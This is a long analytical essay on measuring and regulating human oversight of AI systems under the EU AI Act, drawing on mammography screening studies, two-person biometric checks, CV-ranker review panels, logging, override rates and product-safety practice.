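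In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied how arbitration changes when AI replaces the second reader. They used past mammograms of 45,602 women, after exclusions, from two English screening centres, with more than three years of follow-up. One arm combined the decisions of the original two readers, and the other combined the first reader's decision with that of Google's software. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's rules. Several of the researchers work for Google.

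After arbitration, the AI arm found 49.2% of the cancers and the human arm 48.0%. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to three years later. The AI arm was no worse than the human arm within the study's margin of five percentage points. It needed half as many first and second readings but 53% more arbitrations, and the team estimated a 40% saving in reading time.

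In arbitration, human oversight corrected many of the software's errors but also overturned some correct recalls. Among the cases that went to arbitration, the software had recalled 3,124 women without cancer, and the pairs overruled it for 2,307 of them (73.8%). They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer. The first reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% were still flagged afterwards.

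Not all 93 decisions should be counted as failures of oversight. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of these women, and in 36 of those cases the software had marked the wrong place. It had picked the right women on the wrong evidence, which a careful radiologist might well reject. In another 24 cases, it had marked only the cancer. The pairs often had earlier mammograms, which the software does not analyse, and a spot that has not changed in three years looks harmless. Such extra information usually helps an overseer, but it may sometimes have misled the pairs here.

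Warren and colleagues suggest giving readers feedback on how cases turned out and showing confidence values for each marked region. Both ideas would suit a CV ranker. Most readers only "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five answers. This matters to employers because the people who check a tool may have little trust in it even when it is no worse than a colleague.

### Article 14(5): the Act's own double reading

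The Act requires a second checker only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The 2021 proposal already included a two-person check and, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), also required systems to be able to record who the two checkers were.

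How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If the first catches a share *d* of false matches and the second catches a share *c* of those the first missed, together they catch

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *c*.

Suppose two checkers review 100 false matches, and each alone would catch 60. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 60% of the 40 that the first missed, so together they catch 84 and miss 16. If they tend to err together, and the second misses 80% of those 40, they catch only 68 and miss 32.

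Two checkers can make the same mistake for many reasons. They look at the same blurred image and have had the same training, and the second may know that the first has already said yes. "Separately" in Article 14(5) should at least mean that neither sees the other's answer before giving their own. Recital 73 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website) allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. An operator who has just followed a suspect through a station for ten minutes is unlikely to check the identification independently.

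An assessor can test whether two checkers work independently by inserting known false matches among their cases. If each checker catches 60% alone and the pair catches 68%, the second adds little and the deployer should change the procedure. The assessor should also measure how often the checkers reject correct matches. If each wrongly rejects 4% of them and their mistakes are independent, the pair will block 7.8%, because a single refusal is enough to stop the deployer from acting.

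Arbitration could restore some of these matches, but it can also undo much of the protection. Suppose a third person, who also catches 60% of false matches, decides whenever the first two disagree. Of 100 false matches, the first two both confirm 16 and disagree on 48. The third person confirms 40% of those 48, or about 19, so 35 get through in total, compared with 40 for a single checker. The wording of the article arguably permits this, since two people have confirmed each match. A deployer that wants arbitration should therefore assign it to someone clearly better at the task, as screening programmes try to do by using their most experienced readers.

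The requirement for a second checker does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a legal commentary in French, calls this exemption open to criticism, with reason, since a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The case for an exemption is strongest when there is no time for a second check, for instance if police are looking for a kidnapped child. It is weaker for routine checks, where a second look takes a minute. The rest of Article 14 applies even under the exemption, so the authority would still have to show that one person can oversee the system effectively.

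### Reviewing past cases

In peer review, clinicians re-examine a sample of past decisions. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who compares a new scan with an older one also grades the earlier report. This adds little work because she has to look at the old scan anyway, but she can see her colleague's conclusion and may be reluctant to contradict it. At morbidity and mortality meetings, a department discusses deaths and complications, looks for causes and agrees on changes.

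Mammography is well suited to counting errors this way because interval cancers show which earlier images to re-examine. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports on 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. When radiologists re-examined the screening images, they saw signs of cancer in 37 of them (31.1%) and classed those as potentially missed. The other 82 showed nothing suspicious even in retrospect, so most interval cancers in this group were not evidence of a careless reader.

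The 31% depends on what reviewers count as a miss. In a Swedish study of 429 interval cancers, two radiologists had a third category, "minimal signs", for images that were neither clear misses nor clearly normal (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*). Hindsight also affects the result, because someone who knows that a woman developed cancer will find a faint shadow more suspicious than a colleague who saw it among images from two hundred healthy women. Mixing in images from women who stayed healthy would reduce this effect.

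These reviews also show why random sampling can be a poor way to find rare errors. MASAI's control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. If 31% of those cancers had been visible, as in the Swiss programme, a reviewer would find about one missed cancer in 1,800 mammograms. A department that re-read 500 at random would probably find none and might conclude that its radiologists miss no cancers. Hospitals can avoid this by starting from bad outcomes, but such a sample cannot give the overall error rate.

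The 37 women had already received their diagnosis, so the review could help only later patients, and only if radiologists learned from it. Subelack and colleagues tested whether AI could recognise the risk in these images, so their figures do not show whether review reduces future errors. To claim that it does, a hospital would have to compare its miss rate before and after introducing review.

### What hiring, credit and benefits lack

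Medicine's methods for reviewing work depend on conditions that hiring, credit scoring and public benefits only partly share. Borrowing them is still attractive in these sectors, where providers assess their own systems.

| What medicine has | Situation elsewhere | Possible stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Later evidence of the right answer | Employers and banks learn how the people they accept turn out, but not those they reject. In benefits, an appeal can expose an error, but only if someone appeals | A panel's blind judgement; interviews or small loans for a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system rejected; a full reassessment of sampled benefit claims |
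| A licensed profession | Recruiters and loan officers mostly need no licence. Benefits officials work under administrative law | Written criteria and a qualifying test for reviewers |
| Protected reporting of errors, in some countries | A record of unfair rejections may become evidence against the employer or bank | A promise not to discipline staff for errors they report; outside reviewers |
| Time for review | Managers often judge staff by the number of files they clear | Paid hours for review, fixed in advance |

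The missing evidence about rejected people is the most serious of these gaps. A bank that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower never sees her repay, so its data will make the system look better than it is. The bank could estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by lending to a small random group of them. It could limit the cost by keeping the loans small and choosing people just below its threshold, but it would then learn little about those far below. An employer can do something similar more cheaply by interviewing some of the applicants its system rejected, since an interview doesn't commit it to hiring them.

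Benefits decisions are closer to medicine in that a thorough reassessment can often establish the right answer, because eligibility mostly follows from written rules and facts about a household.

Protection for people who report errors is harder to replace. An employer can promise its recruiters that they will not lose a bonus over a mistake they disclose, but it cannot promise that a court will never see the review file, so lawyers may advise against keeping one. Legislators could shield such reviews from disclosure, but that would make it harder for rejected applicants to prove discrimination. It seems better to leave the evidence available and count a record of honest review in the employer's favour.

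Time is limited in medicine too. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%, yet screening programmes have kept double reading. This suggests that a sector can find time for review if it regards review as part of the job.

### A review panel for CV rankings

Suppose an employer uses the ranker for three months, and it advises rejecting 1,460 applicants. Recruiters reject 1,400 of them and invite the other 60 to an interview. A panel of three experienced recruiters who took no part in these decisions could review them as follows.

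1. Someone outside the panel draws the sample: all 60 applicants whom recruiters restored, 100 chosen at random from the 1,400 they rejected, and 40 whom the ranker had recommended. The last group keeps the panel from assuming that every file is a rejection.
2. That person shuffles the 200 applications and removes the ranking, the recruiter's decision and, as far as possible, the applicant's name, sex and age.
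3. Two panel members separately decide, using written criteria for the vacancy, whether each applicant deserved an interview.
4. The third member settles their disagreements without knowing who said what.
5. The employer compares the results with the original decisions and discusses the errors with the recruiters involved.

Before relying on the panel, the employer should check how well its members agree. Suppose the two reviewers agree on 170 of the 200 applications, or 85%, and each would invite 80 people. Some of this agreement is luck. Two people who each said yes to 40% of files at random would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible:

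κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.69 is respectable for a matter of judgement. With a value of 0.2, the employer would have to improve its criteria before blaming any recruiter for a wrong decision.

Suppose the panel finds that 40 of the 60 restored applicants deserved their interview, and that 6 of the 100 sampled rejections were wrong. If 6% of all 1,400 rejections were wrong, recruiters missed about 84 good applicants and caught 40, a detection rate of 40 / 124, or 32%. They also reversed 20 correct rejections out of roughly 1,336, a false override rate of 1.5%. Both rates cover only the applicants whom the ranker advised rejecting. The employer can estimate both from real decisions, without planting errors.

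The estimate is rough, because with 6 errors in 100 files the true share could be between about 2% and 13%, which puts the detection rate between 19% and 56%. A larger sample would narrow this range. At three minutes per file, the two reviewers need 20 hours and the third another hour and a half, so a large employer could review twice as many files each quarter.

Panel members can agree closely and still be wrong. Three recruiters with similar careers may all undervalue a foreign diploma that the ranker also scores too low, and the review would then miss the error. The employer could add someone to the panel who knows foreign qualifications, and interview a few rejected applicants to check the panel's judgement of their CVs.

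Public benefits already have a similar scheme. In SNAP, the American food-aid programme, state reviewers re-examine a random sample of cases every month, including refusals, and federal reviewers check part of that sample again. The scheme counts the agency's wrong decisions whatever their cause, so it would also count a software mistake that an official failed to correct. SNAP reviewers can check a household's income against the rules, whereas a recruitment panel must first agree on what a good applicant is.

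## How can oversight be checked once the system is in use?

Under the AI Act, some deployers describe their oversight before they first use a system, all deployers monitor the system, providers collect what deployers notice, and authorities investigate when something seems wrong. The Act does not require employers or hospitals to re-examine a sample of decisions every month, as SNAP requires of American states. If nobody measures how well the overseers work, providers and authorities have little evidence to act on.

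### The impact assessment before first use

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how their use of a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected and what harm they risk. It must also describe how it implements the oversight measures set out in the instructions for use, and what it will do if harm occurs. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office, and updates them when something changes.

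The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city council that uses the CV ranker must therefore do the assessment, but a supermarket chain with the same software does not have to. A hospital need not do one for the mammography reader, because the article covers only Annex III systems.

Article 27 requires only a description of the oversight, which cannot show whether the oversight works. The council could write that two trained recruiters review every ranking, even if it does not know how many errors they catch. If it attached the results of a test measuring how many deliberately inserted errors its own staff caught, the authority would have a baseline for later comparison.

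The 2026 amendment saves deployers duplicate work by letting them refer to their data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data, or copy parts of it. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, Fazlioglu's analysis for the privacy association IAPP, lists "greater allowances" for these assessments among the main changes. In similar cases, a deployer may also rely on an assessment the provider has already carried out. This is riskier for oversight because the provider does not know how many files the council's recruiters have to clear each day.

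### From the deployer to the provider

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider, who writes those instructions, decides much of what anyone will later know about oversight. The provider of a recruitment system could, for example, instruct employers to plant a few errors each month and record whether recruiters catch them, which would make this test part of the monitoring duty. If the instructions only require reports of software faults, an employer could arguably comply without ever looking at how its recruiters work. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial law.

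Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets all the requirements for high-risk systems. These include Article 14, so tracking only crashes and ranking accuracy is not enough. However, the article refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and deployers have to inform the provider only "where relevant". The CV company would be wise to cover data sharing in its contracts.

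A provider can also learn things that no single employer can. Suppose 40 employers each plant ten errors in a quarter. One employer can learn very little from ten cases, but the provider has 400 and can compare employers that allow three minutes per file with those that allow one. If the provider had claimed that recruiters catch 60% of errors and they catch only 25%, it may have reason to think that the system does not comply with Article 14. Article 20 would then require it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. That duty gives the provider a motive not to look for such failures, so an authority should be suspicious of a monitoring plan that omits overseers.

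Whether monitoring plans will cover overseers' performance depends partly on a template that does not exist yet. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, listing the elements every plan had to include. The Commission then proposed to drop the harmonised plan, which a document from the Council of the EU describes as "more flexibility". Under the amendment as adopted, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for the CV ranker. Providers must still include a plan in their technical documentation, but the guidance is not binding, so they could leave out overseers' performance even if the template had a heading for it. The manufacturer of the mammography reader can add the required elements to the monitoring plan it already has under device law, provided the protection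 is equivalent.

### What a log has to record

Much of the evidence on oversight of a system in use has to come from logs. Suppose a recruiter opens application 311 at 9:14. The screen shows its rank (212 of 400), a recommendation to reject it and the reason, "limited experience". She opens the CV for eight seconds, confirms the rejection and picks "not qualified" from a list. Reconstructing this review a year later requires the following records.

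| Question | What to record | What a gap would hide |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see? | Software version, rank, advice and explanation as displayed; which documents she opened, and in what order | That she saw the advice before the CV, or never opened the CV |
| For how long? | Time each document was open; number of files that day | That she had eight seconds for each applicant |
| What did she decide? | Any opinion she recorded before seeing the advice; the final decision | That the advice changed her mind |
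| Why? | A short reason in her own words, at least when she overrides and for a sample of the rest | That she picked the first item on the list every time |

How long a CV stays open is only a rough sign of how carefully the recruiter reviewed it. It may stay open for three minutes because she is reading it or because she has left her desk, and an experienced recruiter may need only eight seconds to see that an applicant for a driving job has no licence. Short times are a good reason to look at a review again, but they do not prove that it was careless. Written reasons can also be justifications that the recruiter thought of after making the decision.

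Article 12 requires much less than the table lists. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even this list omits how long those people looked at the match, what they decided and why.

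For the CV ranker, reading the logging article to require a record of overseers' decisions fits its purpose better than requiring only scores and software versions, though no court has ruled on this. The argument is that the logs have to support monitoring under Article 72, which covers compliance with Article 14, and a provider can hardly judge oversight without knowing what overseers decided. Recording the final decision would also cost the company almost nothing. A provider could still argue that scores and software versions are enough, because the article is about tracing "the functioning of the system" and the legislators mentioned reviewers only for biometrics.

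Providers and deployers must both keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's intended purpose requires it. Providers must keep technical documentation available for ten years. For the mammography reader, six months would usually be too short. If a woman gets a clear result in March 2029 and a cancer diagnosis in November 2030, the hospital can find out what the radiologist saw only if it kept the log for 20 months. A retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should therefore cover at least one full screening interval, plus time to investigate. However, data-protection law does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it.

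### Logs as surveillance of workers

Such a log also records the recruiter's working day minute by minute. Her employer could use it to rank her against colleagues, cut her breaks or dismiss her for being slow. This is a serious objection to keeping the log. Annex III of the Act lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, so an employer that ran an AI tool over the logs to score its recruiters would probably be deploying a second high-risk system. The Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees.

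Limiting how employers use the logs also helps keep them reliable. Recruiters who know that their bonus depends on reading time will leave CVs open while they do something else, and the times will no longer show how carefully they read. An employer could replace names with codes, report results by team, leave out keystrokes and mouse movements, and agree with staff representatives not to use the records for pay or routine appraisal. It would still need a procedure for identifying individuals in serious cases, for instance if a reviewer restores rejected applicants only when they share her nationality.

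Logs can also protect recruiters. If an employer blames a recruiter for a discriminatory rejection, a record that she had to clear 400 files that day may be her best defence.

### Why the override rate cannot prove effective oversight

The easiest figure to take from the logs is the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change. The recruiters in the earlier example reviewed 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. They caught 30 errors and reversed 38 correct recommendations, so they overrode 68, or 6.8%. Recruiters who overrode 68 recommendations at random would have the same override rate, but on average they would catch only about three of the 50 errors.

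| Recruiters who override 68 of 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct recommendations reversed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error | 50 | 18 | 18 |
| Perform as in the earlier test | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Override at random (average) | 3.4 | 64.6 | 111.2 |
| Miss every error | 0 | 68 | 118 |

The override rate *r* mixes two kinds of decision. With an error rate *p*, a detection rate *H* and a false override rate *F*,

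*r* = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

One known number cannot determine *H* and *F*, and in live use the employer usually doesn't know *p* either.

Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose the rate falls from 6.8% to 5.1%. The ranker may have improved, so that it makes only 20 wrong recommendations, and recruiters who are as careful as before catch 12 of them while reversing 39 correct ones. Or the ranker may be as bad as before, and tired recruiters now catch only 13 of its 50 errors while still reversing 38 correct recommendations. The first case is good news for the employer, but in the second it should give its recruiters more time.

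A very low override rate is more informative, because the share of errors that overseers catch (*H*) cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate (*r* / *p*), even if every override is justified. From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks changed fewer than one in 100 of the software's decisions. If we assume that 5% of the decisions were wrong, the clerks corrected at most a fifth of the errors. A low override rate can therefore show that oversight is failing, provided someone has estimated the error rate.

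### What tells careful overseers from careless ones

Seeded errors quickly separate careful recruiters from those who override at random. If the employer plants 20 wrong recommendations, careful recruiters with a 60% detection rate will catch about 12, and the others will catch one or two. If each result is independent, recruiters who override at random would catch five or more in only about one trial in 100, and careful recruiters would almost never catch fewer than five. At three minutes per file, the 20 cases take one hour.

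AESIA confines its forced-error mode to test environments because a planted error in live work could harm someone. Airports avoid this problem in live tests by using software that projects the image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test once she has reacted or let the bag pass. An employer could use invented applicants and have the software cancel the decision before any letter goes out. A hospital could insert an old mammogram in which the reader missed a cancer, but it would have to make sure the test image never ends up in a patient's file. Staff should know that tests occur, but not when.

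Planted errors test only whether people catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. A blind second review of real decisions can find others. The quickest version covers only the 68 overrides and takes one reviewer less than three and a half hours, at three minutes each. Reviewers would find 30 of the 68 (44%) justified in the careful group and three or four (5%) in the random group. This version misses errors that recruiters accepted, so the employer also needs to review a sample of the decisions they accepted, as in the review panel described earlier.

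Later outcomes can confirm some of these judgements, particularly in medicine. When a woman develops cancer after a clear result, the hospital can check the log. If the radiologist first marked the area as suspicious and changed her mind after the software found nothing, she may have relied on it too much. If the software marked the tumour and she dismissed the mark, she wrongly overrode it. If neither marked anything, the tumour may have been invisible, and an expert should re-read the image before anyone blames the oversight. The hospital can distinguish these cases only if the log contains the radiologist's first opinion.

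Each successful appeal reveals an error that oversight missed, and often its cause. But the number of appeals depends on whether people know that a system took part in the decision, understand the explanation and have the energy to object. An employer that makes complaining easier may see more successful appeals even if its decisions have improved, so it should use appeals to find the causes of errors and estimate the error rate by sampling decisions.

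### Would anyone report a failure of oversight?

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

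The word "indirectly" matters for oversight because it covers harm that occurs when a person accepts a wrong output. Suppose the ranker places an accountant with a Brazilian degree near the bottom and a recruiter confirms the rejection. For this to be reported, somebody must first notice the mistake, and the applicant sees only a rejection letter. To count as a serious incident, the rejection must also infringe an obligation such as the ban on ethnic discrimination; a mistake alone is not enough. Discrimination often shows up only across thousands of files, none of which would prompt a report on its own. All the deadlines start when someone becomes aware of the incident, so an employer that never samples its decisions may never have anything to report.

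Missed cancers are easier to notice, but the Act's reporting duty for medical devices covers only infringements of fundamental rights. Harm to health is reported under medical device law. Under that law too, a hospital may not see a missed cancer as an incident. If the instructions give a detection rate of 90%, software that misses one cancer in ten is performing as declared, and the radiologist's failure to notice the miss looks like an ordinary diagnostic error.

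Medical devices have had reporting systems for decades, but many failures still go unreported. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals' reports to the FDA covered less than 1% of device problems, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. That figure predates the US law that made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's adverse-event data for about 950 devices with AI functions and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing how safe and effective these devices are. Reporting will probably be worse in recruitment, which has no equivalent of hospital staff trained to recognise harm to patients. An absence of incident reports about a CV ranker would therefore be almost no evidence of how well its overseers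 work.

People can also report oversight failures through two channels that do not require a serious incident. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the authority. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act. Insiders can reveal failures that an incident database may miss, such as a recruiter approving hundreds of rankings a day without opening a CV.

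### Unfinished guidance and a disputed start date

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, companies could comment until 7 November, and the final version was to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have been published. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague and that industry has widely criticised them. The draft is meant to clarify these terms, distinguish the duties of providers and deployers, and explain how the reports relate to those under other EU laws. For the CV ranker, the most useful clarification would be when a pattern of rejections, rather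 than a single one, counts as an incident.

It is also unclear when Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply. The more sensible reading is that they start with the three sections of Chapter III that the amendment postponed, in December 2027 for the CV ranker and August 2028 for the mammography reader. Those sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that the provider's monitoring is supposed to check, and it makes little sense to monitor compliance with requirements that do not apply yet. But the wording supports an earlier date of 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only those sections and the two articles are in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, part of an unofficial online edition of the Act, gives the earlier date. The tracker Digital Policy Alert also treats both articles as applicable since then to products in Section A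 of Annex I, which include medical devices. A cautious manufacturer might therefore set up its reporting procedure now.

### What an authority can investigate

A market surveillance authority can check a system without waiting for an incident report. Providers must give it full access to their documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for its work. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess conformity and other tests have proved insufficient. The EU's general market surveillance regulation also lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections and acquire products under a cover identity, and the Act allows them to use both powers remotely. An inspector could therefore obtain the CV ranker as an ordinary customer would and test it with invented applicants.

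To check human oversight, the inspector also needs the employer's help, because the provider has to hand over only the logs it controls, and the records of what recruiters did may be on the employer's servers. Deployers such as employers must cooperate with authorities, so she could ask one for three months of logs, choose 200 decisions and have experts judge them blind. With the employer's agreement, she could also plant errors in its live system. The Act does not describe either method, but both would give her better evidence of whether oversight works than a training certificate.

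If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority requires the provider or deployer to correct the problem, withdraw the system or recall it within 15 working days at most. Article 82 also lets the authority demand measures when a system complies but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This could become important for oversight, because a provider may have every control in place and a presumption of conformity from a harmonised standard while its customers' recruiters still accept nearly every error the system makes. The authority would not have to prove a breach of Article 14 before demanding measures.

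Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation on Annex III systems. Since the amendment, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents do not show whether an infringement has occurred, the authorities that requested them can ask for a test of the system "through technical means". Testing it with paired CVs would fit that description well, but testing the recruiters fits it less obviously, although their decisions may have caused the discrimination.

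The AI Office supervises some systems because the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. In these cases, the Office's exclusive powers cover the provider, but cover a deployer only if it belongs to the same group of companies. If an unrelated employer used a large model developer's CV ranker, the Office would examine the ranker's interface and instructions, while a national authority would examine the employer's staffing. A national authority that suspects the provider is at fault can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

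### Which authorities are ready?

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Spain already had AESIA, and Italy assigned the tasks to its digital and cybersecurity agencies in a law of September 2025. Others took longer. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports that countries were struggling to appoint enforcers, and that this was one reason the Commission's classification guidelines were delayed. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* reports that national authorities have enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. They therefore have these powers before any high-risk duties apply, so no authority can yet have penalised a provider for ineffective oversight.

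The Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards. Like the requirements for notified bodies, this list does not include expertise in how people work with machines. An authority could borrow that expertise from a labour inspectorate or an aviation regulator, or ask the testing support structures that the Commission must designate.

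### Rulings on token review

Data-protection authorities and courts have more experience with this question, because the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and companies often reply that a person was involved. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require this involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, companies should also record the degree of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, which a deployer can reuse under Article 27 of the AI Act.

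In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the restriction on automated decisions to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber maintained that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court, however, found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

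The Uber ruling concerned the GDPR, but the same problem of proof will arise under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Uber knew what its reviewers had seen and done, but the drivers had no way to find out. An employer in Uber's position would need records of what its recruiters saw, how long they took and how often they changed the outcome. Because a review can be more than symbolic and still miss most errors, the employer would also need a second review of some of those decisions to show whether the changes were right.

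## Where does the regime depart from established product-safety practice?

Uber's review was the drivers' only protection, so the Amsterdam court had to ask whether it was more than symbolic. Product-safety law tries to avoid this situation by relying on people's attention only for the risks that remain after engineers have changed the design and added guards.

### The order of risk reduction

The manufacturer of an industrial press must meet essential requirements laid down in EU law, usually by following harmonised standards, before it can affix the CE marking. EN ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery safety, also tells the manufacturer in what order to reduce risks. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace-safety agency, and IBF Solutions, a company that sells machinery-safety services, both list three steps (the examples are illustrations):

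1. Inherently safe design, such as a press that closes with too little force to crush a finger.
2. Safeguarding and complementary protective measures, such as a light beam that stops the press when a hand crosses it, or an emergency stop.
3. Information for use, such as a warning about the risks that remain.

The order makes sense because each step depends more on the operator than the one before. A weak press cannot crush anyone, and a light beam works even if the operator is exhausted, but a warning works only if she has read it, remembers it and follows it. According to IBF Solutions, a manufacturer may not use the instructions to warn of a hazard that it could have removed at reasonable cost.

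The AI Act keeps most of this structure, including the standards, the CE marking, the notified bodies and market surveillance. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the European Commission wanted to avoid assessing the same product twice. It could build the AI checks into existing procedures because both follow the New Legislative Framework, a common template from 2008. Schnitzer and colleagues find the Act's emphasis on processes and documents consistent with EU product-safety law in general. Article 14 stands out because eight of its 12 requirements directly address a source of risk specific to AI, compared with two of 16 in Article 13 and 27 of 87 overall.

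The Act also keeps a version of the three steps. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's text, lists design, then control measures, then information and training. The article reserves control measures for "risks that cannot be eliminated", which puts design first. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, is therefore only partly right when it says that the article sets no priority among the steps and that the planned standard EN 18228 will.

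The order matters for the CV ranker. In the earlier example with 40 misplaced applicants, recruiters caught a quarter of the errors and 30 people lost their chance. If the company retrains the model and halves the errors, and recruiters still catch a quarter, 15 people lose their chance. To get the same result through oversight alone, recruiters would have to raise their detection rate from 25% to 62.5%. None of the trials of training, warnings or interface aids described earlier showed an improvement that large.

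### A person as the protective measure

Human oversight does not fit neatly into product safety's order of safe design first, then guards, then warnings. A recruiter who checks an AI system's rankings acts as a guard, because she is supposed to stop errors that the design did not prevent. But she is only as dependable as a warning, because both depend on a person's attention. In machinery safety, an emergency stop like the "stop" button in Article 14 supplements guards and does not replace them.

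Engineers expect a guard to be much more reliable than human overseers have been in experiments. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, sets four levels of reliability, and even the lowest requires a function that acts only occasionally to fail less than one time in ten. In the mammogram study, even the very experienced radiologists chose a wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is loose, since a wrong category does not always harm the patient and reading a scan is harder than detecting a hand. Still, no engineer would accept a guard that failed that often as the main protection against a serious hazard.

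For many errors, however, nobody can build a guard. A sensor can detect a hand in a press, but not that the ranker has misjudged a career break. If the company could program a check for that error, it could correct the ranker instead. A recruiter can telephone the applicant and ask about the break, which is a good reason to require a person.

The Act also leaves this safeguard to an organisation that nobody assesses before use. A press is sold with its guard attached, whereas the recruiter who oversees the CV ranker works for the company that uses it. That company, like any deployer, must follow the instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures. A hospital could therefore hardly ignore a clear instruction to record a first opinion. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) goes slightly too far when it argues that providers must specify oversight measures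 but deployers are not required to implement them. The paper is right, though, that it is unclear whether the general duty to follow instructions covers complex arrangements, such as a second review of sampled decisions.

The European Union's 2026 amendment further weakens the Act's general duty on training. Providers and deployers must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems still need the competence that Article 26 requires, though nobody checks it in advance.

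Machinery law also leaves some responsibility for safety to employers. According to OSHwiki, both manufacturers and users should take all available measures. No authority certifies a factory before it switches on a press. Certifying deployers of AI would be impractical, because if the CV company had 400 customers, each would need an assessment, and another whenever it changed its staffing. But a machine's guard still protects factory workers when training fails, whereas an employer whose recruiters stop paying attention may have no other protection. Authorities therefore have more reason to check deployers of AI after the sale than users of machinery.

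### Rights without a tolerable level of harm

The manufacturer of a press can estimate how often it will injure someone and compare that figure with those for similar machines. Article 9 extends this method to fundamental rights and requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

Legislators have never agreed on a comparable figure for rights, such as how many applicants a recruitment system may discriminate against, and courts do not use one. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limitation of a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate.

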